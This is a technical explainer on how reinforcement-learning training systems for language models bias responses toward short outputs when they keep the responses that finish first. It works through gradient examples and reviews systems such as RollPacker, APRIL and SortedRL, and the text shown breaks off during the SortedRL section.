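# Length bias in reinforcement learning for language models: how collecting the responses that finish first favours short outputs

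## How reinforcement learning collects responses, and why their length matters

Reinforcement learning is a stage of language-model training that comes after the model has learned to predict text. The model writes responses to a set of tasks, a scoring procedure grades them, and an optimizer adjusts the model so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to follow instructions, solve math problems, write software and operate tools.

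In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own outputs, which take very different amounts of time to produce. A short response may finish in seconds while a long one runs for many minutes. Waiting for the slow responses leaves expensive hardware idle, but training without waiting can put too many short responses in the sample. This imbalance is one source of length bias, a systematic push toward shorter or longer outputs that does not come from their quality.

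### One training step

A training step begins with a batch of prompts, each a single task such as a geometry problem or a request to repair a program. The model generates several responses to each prompt, writing each one token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word). A response is one complete output, which engineers also call a rollout, or a trajectory if it includes tool calls and their results. The responses to one prompt form a group.

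The system then gives each response a numerical score, called its reward. It compares the rewards within each group, uses the comparison to update the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and sends the new weights to the machines that generate text. Then it sends out the next batch of prompts.

Limits on response length have risen quickly. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sampled 64 responses per question and cut each off at 1,024 tokens. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested *DORA*, a training system from the Chinese company Meituan, with 16 responses to each of 512 prompts and a limit of about 30,000 tokens.

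Rewards come from two kinds of source. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare outputs, and a second neural network, called a reward model, learns from their comparisons to predict which output they would prefer. This suits tasks with no single right answer, such as advice or summaries. When answers can be checked, a program can score them instead. The French company Mistral used this method to train *Magistral* (2025), its first reasoning model. For math problems, the checker extracted the final answer and compared it with a reference solution. For programming problems, it ran the code against 20 tests. A response in the required format earned 0.1, and a correct one earned another 0.9.

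Models tend to write long chains of reasoning when solving problems with checkable answers, so slow responses are a bigger problem in training on such problems. Training from human feedback also has a length problem, but it arises because reward models can give higher scores to long answers.

### From rewards to an update

The model assigns a probability to every possible response, and in that capacity it goes by the name of policy. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $R(x,y)$ for the reward. Training tries to raise $J(\theta)$, the average reward the policy earns. The direction in which to move the weights is the policy gradient, which Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in several forms. A simple one is

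$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts and over responses drawn from the policy. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights most increases the probability of $y$. The number in front of it, the reward minus a baseline $b$, sets the size and sign of the change. A response that scores above the baseline becomes more likely, and one that scores below it becomes less likely.

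Subtracting a baseline reduces noise without changing the average gradient. Because probabilities sum to one, making some responses more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ therefore averages to zero over the policy's own responses, and so does any constant multiple of it. This holds only if responses reach the optimizer in the proportions in which the policy generates them. Selection by completion time, meaning any rule under which a response's chance of entering training depends on how soon it finishes, violates that condition.

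Earlier methods often trained a further network, about as large as the policy, to supply the baseline. Shao and colleagues dropped it and used the average reward of the group. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, is now in wide use. It gives response $i$ in a group of $G$ responses the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

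where $r_1, \dots, r_G$ are the group's rewards and $\mathrm{std}$ is their standard deviation. The advantage takes the place of $R(x,y) - b$ in the policy gradient, and every token of the response receives the same value. Some later versions leave out the division by the standard deviation, so that the advantage is just the reward minus the baseline.

Suppose a group has eight responses, two of them correct (reward 1) and six wrong (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If six of the eight had been correct, each correct response would have got only about 0.58. A response's effect on the model therefore depends on the other responses in its group. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing, which is why Mistral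 filtered out such groups.

### Why one long response holds up a step

A language model generates text one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. The weight update can process a response's tokens in parallel because the whole response already exists. Hu and colleagues treat the time per generated token as roughly constant for a fixed number of simultaneous requests. On that approximation, generating a batch takes about $\tau \times L_{\max}$, where $\tau$ is the time per token and $L_{\max}$ is the length of the longest response.

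Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source training libraries, calculates that a 32-billion-parameter model on one high-end GPU takes about 14 minutes to generate 512 responses of 2,000 tokens each. At 32,000 tokens each, it takes about 3.7 hours. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollPacker*, timed whole training steps with a 14-billion-parameter model and found that generation took 66 to 72 percent of the time, scoring 5 to 13 percent, and the weight update 21 to 23 percent.

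In synchronous training, each update waits until the whole batch of responses has finished. Every response therefore comes from the current policy, as the policy gradient assumes, but hardware sits idle during the wait. A response still running after most of its batch has finished is called a straggler, and a single one can hold up all the other machines.

*TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the longest request determines the duration of a generation step, using four engines that each ran a copy of the model. A step takes at least as long as its longest request, and at least as long as the total work divided by the number of engines. In every workload the first bound was the larger, and the median step finished within 1.4 percent of it. In one workload the median request took 5 seconds, but in one step the engines that had run out of work sat idle until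 a 94-second request ended. A scheduler given the length of every response in advance finished within 0.2 percent of the ordinary scheduler's time.

Distributing the work better before generation starts can therefore do very little to shorten such a step. Gholipour and colleagues conclude that the only ways to shorten it are to make the longest request run faster or to stop that request before it finishes. Stopping it early changes which responses the model learns from.

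Larger groups make the delay worse. If one response in a hundred is extremely long, a group of 8 contains at least one about 8 percent of the time, and a batch of 1,000 almost always does. Khan, Ahmed and colleagues also found, in *Faster Synchronous On-Policy RL via Straggler-Aware Group Sizing* (2026), that the ratio of the longest response to the mean rose during training at every group size they tried.

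### Measured lengths

In published measurements, most responses are fairly short and a few are very long, though the measurements differ in how extreme the long ones are. In the table, the 99th percentile is the length that only one response in a hundred exceeds.

| Source | Tasks and length limit | Typical length (tokens) | Long end (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Maths, code and answers graded by another model; 16,000 | 75th percentile: 755 to about 1,100 | Longest: up to 16,000 |
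| Hu and colleagues | Maths; 30,000 | Mean: about 2,400 | Longest: about 30,000 |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Mixed tasks | Median: 366 | 99th percentile: 6,269 |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Competition maths; 8,192 | Median: 5,434 | 99th percentile: 8,192 |

Hu and colleagues report that in mathematics and coding, the 99th percentile of response length can be more than ten times the median. Gao and colleagues found that their longest responses were 25 to 32 times the median length. Mistral's engineers describe a smaller spread, with the longest responses taking up to five times as long as the shortest.

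The 8,192 tokens in the last row are the length limit, at which the system cuts a response off (truncation) whether or not it has reached an answer. This hides part of the tail, so the same model would have shown a wider spread with a higher limit.

The spread in response lengths leaves hardware idle. In the simplest arrangement, every slot in a batch stays occupied until the last response ends. *Olmo 3* (2025) calculates the wasted share of computation in this case as the maximum length minus the average length, divided by the maximum. For the lengths that Hu and colleagues report, this share is 92 percent.

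When a model uses tools, completion time depends somewhat less on response length. In the coding task that *Heddle* (2026) uses as its example, the time spent running tools is as unevenly distributed as the time spent generating tokens, with most trajectories taking little time and a few taking far more. In the paper's profile of training with tools, the slowest trajectory took more than four times as long as the median. A rule that favours responses that finish early will therefore favour those with quick tool calls as well as those with short texts.

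Some of the variation in length comes from the prompts, since hard problems need more work. But *DARTS* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found a long tail among responses to a single prompt, with the longest sometimes more than ten times the mean length. On some prompts, the correct responses were shorter on average, and the long responses were padded or stuck in faulty loops. On prompts that needed extended reasoning, such as complex proofs, the correct responses were generally longer, and short responses often came from superficial errors or premature conclusions. Dropping the long responses would therefore remove a disproportionate share of the incorrect responses on the first kind of prompt and of the correct responses on the second.

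Researchers disagree about how useful long responses are. Hu and colleagues, citing earlier work on reasoning models, call them indispensable, while Wang and colleagues consider a substantial portion of them ineffective. The prompt-by-prompt comparison is consistent with both views, and it suggests that length alone is a poor predictor of whether a missing response would have helped.

### Training without waiting

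Asynchronous training runs generation and weight updates at the same time, usually on separate sets of GPUs. Finished responses go into a buffer, and the trainer takes its next batch from there while slower ones keep running. Hugging Face found that the libraries in its survey had converged on this design. In RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), for example, the trainer takes whichever groups of responses to the same prompt have finished, so one slow response delays the rest of its group. This design avoids holding up training for slow responses, but the generation engines can still sit idle. When Gholipour and colleagues let the trainer use data up to two steps old, the idle share of engine time on one workload rose from 17 to about 27 percent, because extra requests piled up on engines that were already busy.

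Staleness is the number of model updates between generating a response and training on it. A slow response may finish after several updates, so it comes from an older policy than the one being trained. Importance weights, which scale a response's influence by how much more or less likely the current policy is to produce it than the older one, can correct for some of this drift, but not for responses that never reach training. Most systems also limit staleness. *Miles v0.1* measures a group's staleness from the oldest weights that produced any part of it, and drops groups that exceed the limit or time out. The training system for *INTELLECT-3* (2025) updates the model's weights while responses are still being generated, and discards any response that spans too many versions. Long responses are the most likely to exceed such limits, so rules meant to exclude old data can also exclude long responses.

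### Where length bias enters

Length bias can enter this process when the system collects responses, weights their tokens, or rewards them. What follows is mainly about collection. For *Magistral*, Mistral's engineers required a system that introduced no bias on sequence lengths, even though short responses finish sooner. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how this bias arises at the start of an asynchronous run, when a trainer that takes responses in order of arrival learns from a sample skewed toward short ones.

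Weighting affects responses that have already reached the trainer. Lambert describes three common ways of averaging over tokens to get the loss, the single number the optimizer needs, and each gives short and long responses different amounts of influence. Rewards can also favour one length, either by accident, as when a reward model gives long answers higher scores, or by design. Mistral, for example, subtracted up to 0.1 from the reward for responses that came close to the length limit or passed it. These influences can act in the same run and have opposite effects on length, so a change in average response length is not enough to identify its cause.

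## What keeping only the first finished responses does to learning

A trainer that keeps only the first responses to finish gets too few long ones. This skewed sample can push the model toward long responses, toward short ones, or in neither direction, depending largely on the baseline. An invented example, small enough to check by hand, shows all three outcomes.

### One prompt and two lengths

Suppose a model answers a prompt briefly half the time and at length the other half. Its short responses are correct 40 percent of the time and its long ones 80 percent, so its accuracy on this prompt is 60 percent. A correct response earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Sound training should make long responses more common, since they are correct more often.

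Let $k(L)$ be the chance that a response of length $L$ finishes early enough to enter training. Each response's expected contribution to the update shrinks by this factor, so training follows a policy gradient weighted by $k(L)$:

$$g_k = \mathbb{E}\big[k(L)\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The average is still over everything the policy generates, including responses that the trainer never sees. For a fixed baseline $b$, the expression splits into two parts:

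$$g_k = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[k(L)\,R] \;-\; b\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[k(L)]$$

The first part makes the model more likely to write responses that are both correct and on time. The second makes it less likely to finish on time, whether or not the response is correct, in proportion to the baseline $b$. When the trainer keeps every response, $\mathbb{E}[k(L)]$ equals 1 for any policy, so the second part is zero. When the trainer selects by completion time, the second part remains, so the choice of baseline affects what the model learns.

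(The formula treats $k$ as a fixed function of length. In a real system, a response's chance of making the cut also depends on how long the rest of the batch takes.)

In the example, the policy has one thing to learn: the log-odds of answering at length, which is the logarithm of the probability of a long response divided by the probability of a short one. At even odds, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is +0.5 for a long response and −0.5 for a short one. With everything kept, the average push on the log-odds, per launched response, is

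$$0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \;-\; 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 \;=\; +0.10$$

Now let the system keep every short response but only one long response in five. For each response launched, the trainer receives 0.5 short ones and 0.1 long ones on average. The mean reward among these is $(0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.8)/0.6$, or about 0.467. Long responses beat this baseline by 0.333 on average, and short ones miss it by 0.067. The push is

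$$0.1 \times 0.333 \times 0.5 \;+\; 0.5 \times 0.067 \times 0.5 \;\approx\; +0.033$$

This still favours long responses, but at a third of the original strength. Without a baseline, the same sample gives $0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = -0.06$, so training shortens the model's responses even though its longer ones are twice as accurate.

| Long responses kept | Baseline is the mean of kept responses | No baseline |
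|---|---|---|
| All | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Half | +0.067 | 0 |
| One in five | +0.033 | −0.06 |
| None | 0 | −0.10 |

If the baseline is computed only from the responses the system keeps, the push toward long responses weakens as the system drops more of them, but it never becomes a push toward short ones. Once the system has dropped every long response, short responses are compared only with each other, and the model learns nothing about length.

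Many systems launch extra responses until they fill a batch of fixed size, so the push per trained response is more relevant. Dividing by the 0.6 responses that are kept gives +0.056 with the kept-only baseline and −0.10 without a baseline. GRPO's division by the standard deviation roughly doubles the figures in the middle column without changing their signs.

### Why the baseline decides the direction

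The kept-only baseline works as well as it does because the two parts of the gradient then combine into the gradient of accuracy among kept responses, multiplied by the share of responses kept. Dropping responses by length alone leaves fewer long ones in the sample, but those that remain are still correct 80 percent of the time, more often than the short ones.

Without a baseline, the update follows the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[k(L)\,R]$, the rate of responses that are correct and on time. Scoring every late response as a failure and training on it would give the same −0.06. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) separates methods that correctly estimate the intended gradient from methods that correctly estimate the gradient of a changed objective. Training without a baseline belongs to the second group.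 The changed objective may be the right one if late answers are worthless to the user, but it is a poor choice if lateness only reflects how busy the training hardware was.

A common way to train without a baseline is to sample responses, keep the correct ones, and train the model to imitate them. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that when no reward is negative, this kind of update moves the policy toward the sampling distribution, with each response weighted in proportion to its reward. In the example, two thirds of all correct responses are long, but long responses make up only 29 percent of the correct ones that finish in time. If the model fully matched its target in each round of training, the share of long responses would fall from 50 percent to 29, then 14, then 6. If the developer kept every correct response, including those that finish late, the share would rise to 67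 percent, then 80, then 89.

A wrong baseline can have the same effect as a missing one. With one long response in five kept, the push for any baseline $b$ is $0.2b - 0.06$, so it favours short responses whenever $b$ is below 0.3. Suppose the trainer counts the missing long responses as zeros when it averages the group's rewards, then leaves them out of the update. The baseline drops to 0.28 and the push to −0.004. If no long response is kept, the baseline is 0.20 and the push is −0.05. In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, kalomaze objects to the same inconsistency in systems that mask truncated responses, where the excluded responses still affect the baseline but the trainer otherwise ignores them.

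Some methods deliberately lower the baseline. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) analyses one called AsymRE, which gives more weight to high-reward responses and suppresses low-reward ones less. The reasoning is that another policy's failures are not very useful to learn from. That may hold for old data, but lowering the baseline is risky when responses are also selected by completion time. In the example, lowering the kept-only baseline by more than 0.167 makes training favour short responses.

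These figures assume a group large enough for its mean reward to be exact. Real groups are small, and each response's own reward is included in the mean it is compared with. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) shows that this multiplies the average gradient by $1 - 1/N$ in a group of $N$. For a group of eight, the push is +0.0875 when every response is kept and about +0.026 when only one long response in five is kept. In the second case, 43 percent of groups keep no long response, and the model learns nothing about length from them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a real run close to this extreme, in which masking truncated responses left too few responses per group to differ in reward, and progress stopped.

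By the same arithmetic, mild selection has little effect. Dropping one long response in ten, which is 5 percent of all responses in the example, lowers the push from +0.10 to +0.095. In a single-seed test on competition maths, Gholipour and colleagues saw no fall in training reward when *TAILROLL* stopped at most 5 percent of responses per step.

### Whether long responses are the better ones

The example assumes that long responses are more accurate. In most measurements on reasoning models, shorter responses to the same question are the more accurate ones. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) examined ten reasoning models on maths and science questions and found that shorter reasoning on the same question tended to be more accurate. *ShorterBetter* (2025) sampled ten responses to each of 150 maths problems from two small models. On problems with both correct and incorrect responses,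 the incorrect ones were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other.

These are correlations, and a model may write a long response because it is already failing to solve the problem. This doesn't change the example, because the push depends on how often the model's long and short responses succeed, whatever the reason.

Swapping the two accuracies, so that short responses are right 80 percent of the time and long ones 40 percent, reverses the full-sample push to −0.10, which favours short responses. Keeping only one in five long responses, and computing the baseline from the kept responses alone, again shrinks the push by two thirds, to −0.033. A system that discards slow, rambling failures can therefore take longer to train the model out of rambling than one that waits for them and marks them wrong. kalomaze makes this point about masking, which he calls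 "the absence of pressure". Without a baseline the push is −0.18, so imitating only the successes that finish in time exaggerates a correct preference for short responses.

Accuracy measured on the kept responses is also misleading. The policy is right 60 percent of the time in both versions of the example, but accuracy among kept responses is 47 percent when long responses are more accurate and 73 percent when short ones are. If training reward rises after a developer starts dropping slow responses, the rise may therefore come from the dropping alone. Held-out evaluation avoids this problem because it counts every response.

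Very short responses are not reliably good either. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that correct responses to a question were concentrated among the shorter and moderately long samples, while overly brief ones often lacked the reasoning needed to reach an answer. Keeping the first responses to finish would keep these premature answers along with the efficient ones. Wang and colleagues likewise compared prompts and found that long responses were padded on some and necessary on others.

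*BPPO* (2026) deliberately tested severe selection within a prompt. From each group of responses, it trained only on the opening portions of the shortest correct one and the shortest incorrect one. Even with groups of 32, accuracy stayed comparable to training on the full group, with minor drops in some settings, and the model's responses became shorter. This is fair evidence that a trainer can ignore most long responses to a prompt without much harm to accuracy. But a pair chosen this way always contains a success and a failure to compare, which selection by completion time does not guarantee. *BPPO* also still drew a pair from hard prompts that produced both outcomes, whereas a completion-time rule can lose those prompts altogether.

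### Losing whole prompts

Keeping only the first finished responses to a prompt affects how well those responses can be compared with each other. A system can avoid this by keeping or dropping each prompt's whole group of responses, so that every remaining group is complete and has a correct baseline, but the questions that take longest to answer then appear too rarely in training.

Gholipour and colleagues explain in their survey that if prompts occur with frequency $d(x)$ and a rule keeps each with probability proportional to a weight $w(x)$, training proceeds as if prompts had occurred with frequency proportional to $w(x)\,d(x)$. Unless the trainer corrects for this, it optimizes average reward over this new distribution of prompts instead of the original one.

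*TailSieve* (2026) found that differences between prompts account for most of the variance in response length. Each prompt's response length at one checkpoint saved during training also predicted which prompts would be slowest at the next, with a score of 0.957 to 0.985, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A rule that drops the slowest prompts would therefore tend to drop the same ones repeatedly. Gholipour and colleagues note in their survey that permanently removing prompts has another drawback, because if the model later gets worse at them, nobody finds out unless the system tries them again.

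Slow prompts also tend to be hard. In *DORA*'s training logs, Hu and colleagues compared groups used before the next weight update with groups that arrived one update late. The on-time groups had a pass rate of 58.9 percent, compared with 55.6 percent for the late groups, whose responses were 47 percent longer at the median. Among problems of similar difficulty, the gap in pass rate shrank to less than one percentage point in every band, so the late groups did worse because they contained harder problems. A system that stopped collecting at the first update would have trained on somewhat easier problems, though the 3.3-point difference in pass rate is modest.

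Hu and colleagues argue that discarding long responses removes the most valuable training data. A model trained with GRPO learns most from groups that mix successes and failures, and in the paper's logs, responses in groups with 4 to 11 correct out of 16 were 26 to 34 percent longer than those in groups the model almost always solved. However, the longest responses were in the hardest groups, which had one to three correct, and rewards in those groups varied less than half as much as in the middle groups. A strict cutoff would therefore discard some of the most useful data along with a good deal of less useful data. The logs also came from a system that kept every response, so Hu and colleagues could only predict the effect of discarding long ones.

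In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) at Tencent describe a production-scale run that trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal, some of which took 300 or more tool calls. Their scheduler launched 560 attempts for a batch of 512, accepted the first 512 to finish, and cancelled the rest. In one step it cancelled 48 of 561. Each task got only one attempt, so cancelling it removed the task from that step. The cancelled attempts came disproportionately from the hardest task families, and shuffling the tasks beforehand could not prevent this. The monitoring did not reveal the problem, because a counter of completed batches showed every batch as full.

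Yang and colleagues made only one attempt per task, so they had no group mean to subtract. Instead they used a critic, a second network that predicts the reward, and trained it on the accepted attempts. This made their baseline close to a kept-only one, which is the safer kind. The model's score on a held-out terminal benchmark rose from 49.4 to 64.0 percent during the run, so losing about 9 percent of attempts did not prevent substantial learning. Many of the remaining failures were on tasks that ran to hundreds of turns and timed out. The researchers link these failures to the cancelled attempts, but such tasks would probably be the last to improve under any collection rule, and there is no matching run without cancellations to compare against.

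Losing prompts can also reverse the push on length, even when every baseline is correct. Suppose the example includes a second, easier prompt, which the model also answers at length half the time. Short responses to it are right 90 percent of the time and long ones 70 percent, so the push is −0.05. If the model has a single general tendency to write at length, and both prompts are equally common, this push and the hard prompt's +0.10 average to +0.025. If the system keeps every group from the easy prompt but only one in five from the hard prompt, the average per launched group becomes $0.5 \times (-0.05) + 0.1 \times 0.10 = -0.015$. The model then learns to write shorter responses because it trains mostly on the prompt where short responses are more often right. The strength of this effect in practice depends on how well a model can learn separate habits for easy and hard questions.

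The closest measurement comes from *LearnAlign* (2025), which compared ways of choosing training prompts in advance rather than keeping the responses that finish first. Because gradients shrink as responses get longer, a method that favoured large gradients chose prompts with short responses. Training on them produced much shorter responses and lower performance than *LearnAlign*'s own method, which chose prompts based on their success rate. The prompts differed in other ways too, so length may not explain the whole difference. Gao and colleagues warn of the same distortion when a system systematically excludes long prompts, but found almost identical accuracy curves when they trained on such prompts later instead of excluding them.

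Any selection rule also leaves the trainer with less data, so a cleaner test would compare its results with those from dropping the same number of responses or groups at random. The survey by Gholipour and colleagues recommends this control, but none of the studies above used it to test selection by completion time.

### Undoing the selection with weights

If the system knows each response's chance of being kept, it can correct for the selection. Inverse-probability weighting multiplies each kept response by $1/k(L)$. In the first example, one long response in five survives, so each survivor counts five times:

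$$0.1 \times 5 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \;-\; 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 \;=\; +0.10$$

Weighting each surviving response by one over its chance of surviving restores the full expected gradient. This holds with or without a baseline, because the weights also make the baseline's contribution average to zero again, which selection had prevented. The same correction works between prompts if each surviving group is weighted by one over its prompt's chance of surviving.

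Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?*, prove that reweighting tokens can correct the bias from cutting responses short in distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher's feedback on each token the student writes. If a token has probability $p_t$ of appearing before the cutoff and is weighted by $1/p_t$ when it does, its expected contribution is the same as if every response had run to its end. *PS-PPO* (2026) applies the same weighting to GRPO, training on the opening portions of responses, and notes that cutting responses short without reweighting biases the update.

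The importance weights that asynchronous systems apply to stale responses are no substitute, because they ignore whether the trainer waited for a response.

Weighting makes updates noisier. In the example, if the trainer keeps every response and uses a baseline of 0.6, each launched response's contribution to the update has a variance of 0.05. If it keeps and weights one long response in five, the variance rises to 0.15, so it needs three times as many launched responses for the same precision. If it kept only one long response in a hundred, it would need about fifty times as many as when it keeps everything. Each long response it kept would also have a weight of 100 and could dominate the update that included it.

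This problem is severe for Zhang and colleagues. If a response is equally likely to stop at any position up to a limit of $L$ tokens, the last position survives with probability $1/L$ and gets a weight of $L$, or 8,192 for a limit of 8,192 tokens. They therefore let responses stop only at the ends of blocks. Blocks of 1,024 tokens reduce that largest weight to 8 but require generating more tokens. Capping the weights takes less computation, but it brings back some of the bias. In the example, a cap of 2 with no baseline leaves the push at −0.02, still in the wrong direction.

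The weights also have to be accurate. Zhang and colleagues draw each stopping point at random before generation begins, so they know the probabilities exactly. A system that keeps the first responses to finish would have to estimate them from past completion times, which change with the hardware load and the policy. Distillation can also use a response stopped halfway, because the teacher can score each token as it is generated. In training on checkable answers, such a response has no final answer to score, so the trainer can reweight only the long responses that finished.

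If no long response ever finishes in time, weighting cannot correct the bias, because the sample contains no information about the scores long responses would have received. In the example, weighting the short responses by 1 still gives −0.10 without a baseline and 0 with a kept-only baseline. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) states the general condition for this kind of correction, which is that every response the policy could produce must have some chance of being sampled. A hard time limit violates this condition for every response that takes longer than the limit. *PS-PPO* and Zhang and colleagues both meet the condition for tokens by keeping every retention probability above zero, so some responses must still run to the end.

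## Launching extra responses and keeping the fastest: RollPacker, APRIL and SortedRL

A system can avoid waiting for stragglers by over-launching, which means starting more responses than an update needs and training as soon as enough have finished. Suppose an update needs 1,000 responses and one response in a hundred is extremely long. If the system launches exactly 1,000, it will almost certainly have to wait for at least one of these. With 1,100 launched, about 11 would be extremely long, but the system could fill its batch from the rest. The update would come much sooner, but it would contain none of the extremely long responses.

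Launching extra responses adds little time. A GPU generating text spends most of its time reading from memory, so it can generate more responses at once without slowing down much. In Gao and colleagues' tests of RollPacker, the time per token varied by a factor of only 1.23 as the number of simultaneous responses rose from 32 to 64. Memory is the tighter limit. In one of their tests, the generation engine ran out of memory and had to set responses aside 1.79 times as often with over-launching as without it.

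How much this affects learning depends on what the system does with the responses it didn't wait for. In Tencent's terminal-agent run, Yang and colleagues cancelled them. They gave partial credit for progress on hard tasks, but point out that no reward, however detailed, can recover anything from a cancelled attempt. They kept over-launching for its speed and call its effect on long tasks an open trade-off. In *TAILROLL*, Gholipour and colleagues also end slow responses permanently. RollPacker, APRIL and SortedRL return to slow prompts later, but differ in how much of the unfinished work they keep.

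### RollPacker: queueing slow prompts

RollPacker is a synchronous system. In its default setting, an update uses 128 prompts with eight responses each. Most updates follow a "short round", and every fifth follows a "long round":

1. In a short round, the system launches 160 prompts with ten responses each, or 1,600 responses in all.
2. A prompt is complete once eight of its ten responses have finished. The system then aborts the other two.
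3. Once 128 prompts are complete, the system stops the remaining 32 and puts those prompts in a queue. It updates the model on the 1,024 responses it has kept.
4. After four short rounds, the queue holds 128 prompts. The system runs them in a long round with eight responses each and waits for all of them.

Over the five rounds, the model trains on all 640 prompts once each. Gao and colleagues therefore argue that their method only changes the order of training, "without altering the underlying sample distribution", but this is true only of the prompts. The system drops the slowest two of the ten responses to each of the 512 prompts completed in short rounds, and never returns to those 1,024 responses. The paper's diagram distinguishes the dropped responses from the prompts that go into the queue, and Gao and colleagues wrote in the first version that launching extra responses lets the system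 "discard long-tail responses".

In the previous section's two-length example, where long responses are more accurate, keeping the first eight of ten responses lowers the share of long responses in training from 50 to 38 percent. With the group's mean as baseline, the push toward long responses falls from +0.0875 to about +0.079. The model still learns to favour long responses, but about 10 percent more slowly.

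The queue can also shift the sample toward short responses. By the time a long round begins, the model has changed, so synchronous training requires new responses to the queued prompts. This gives prompts that happened to draw long responses another chance to produce short ones. Suppose 160 prompts each get one response, and every prompt is equally likely to produce a short or a long one. On average, the first 128 responses to finish would be the 80 short ones and 48 of the long ones. The 32 queued prompts would then produce 16 short and 16 long responses, so 40 percent of all the responses used would be long instead of 50 percent.

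This second effect should be smaller in practice. *TailSieve* found that most of the variation in length comes from differences between prompts, so a queued prompt will usually produce long responses again. RollPacker also uses several responses to assess each prompt, so the outcome depends less on one unusually long response.

Gao and colleagues tested RollPacker on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, using a mixture of maths, programming and general questions. Training ran 2.03, 2.22 and 2.56 times as fast as with veRL, an open-source library that waited for every response. The short and long rounds alone made training 1.30, 1.48 and 2.21 times as fast. The rest of the speedup came from improvements that do not affect which responses the model learns from, such as scoring responses while others were still being generated.

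They also measured how much time each kind of over-launching saves. The table gives the average generation time per round, in seconds, when the system launches 25 percent extra.

| Length limit (tokens) | No extras | Extra responses only | Extra prompts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 82 | 71 | 72 | 47 |
| 16,000 | 277 | 232 | 169 | 88 |
| 32,000 | 673 | 655 | 259 | 170 |

Extra responses on their own save little time, because a hard prompt tends to produce long responses every time. At the highest length limit, extra prompts alone provide more than four fifths of the total saving, so a developer training with very long responses could stop discarding responses within a prompt and keep most of the speedup. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, extra prompts alone provide less than a third.

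RollPacker's validation scores over about 80 training steps were nearly the same as veRL's for all three models, and rose faster at first. Gao and colleagues suggest that the more even response lengths in each batch caused this early lead. The scores are good evidence against a large loss of accuracy but weaker evidence against a gradual drift toward short responses, because 80 steps is a short run and an average over several kinds of task can hide a loss on the problems that need the longest answers.

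### APRIL: continuing where the response stopped

*APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) saves the unfinished text as well as the prompt. The standard update uses 32 prompts with eight responses each. APRIL launches 64 prompts and stops generation once it has enough complete groups for the update. It stores the unfinished responses, and at the next step the updated model continues them before starting new ones. A single response may therefore contain text from two or more versions of the model.

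APRIL also keeps each group together. If six of a prompt's eight responses have finished, it stores those six until the other two finish. The fastest responses therefore never form a group of their own, and the baseline is always the mean of a complete group. Waiting for whole groups adds fairly little time because responses to the same prompt tend to be similar in length. The standard deviation of length within a group was usually below 1,500 tokens under GRPO and below 2,400 under DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, compared with 4,000 to 4,500 across a whole batch.

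APRIL continues each unfinished response instead of replacing it with a new one that might be shorter. The disadvantage is that about 40 percent of the tokens in a typical step came from earlier versions of the model. No response in the experiments needed more than five versions of the model to finish, and Zhou and colleagues leave open whether training would stay stable with more.

The APRIL paper reports results for models of 4 and 8 billion parameters trained on three maths datasets. APRIL generated 24 to 50 percent more tokens per second with GRPO and 9 to 14 percent more with DAPO, an average gain of 22.5 percent. Across twelve comparisons, the final accuracy of models trained with APRIL was on average 2.1 percentage points higher on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.

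Two of those comparisons account for most of the gain in accuracy. With the smaller model on the DeepMath dataset, APRIL scored 8.2 points higher under GRPO and 12.8 points higher under DAPO. The average gain in the other ten was only 0.4 points, and APRIL did slightly worse in four of them. Zhou and colleagues report that in several runs without APRIL, responses suddenly grew until they all hit the length limit, and accuracy fell. If the two large gains came from such runs, they mainly reflect the failure of the standard method. The safer conclusion is that continuing responses under a newer model did no clear harm in these tests.

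Hu and colleagues object to continuing a response with an updated model, because GRPO and similar methods assume that a single version of the model wrote the whole response. When they tested a comparable method on a 32-billion-parameter model, its training reward rose more slowly than *DORA*'s. Continuing a response also takes extra computation, because the updated model must first process all the text written so far.

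### SortedRL: short responses first, on purpose

In *SortedRL*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat the early arrival of short responses as an advantage. Short responses tend to come from easier problems, so training on responses in the order they finish takes the model from easier problems to harder ones, an ordering known as a curriculum. Training in this order also keeps the data fresh, since the model can learn from the short responses and then use its new weights to generate the longer ones.

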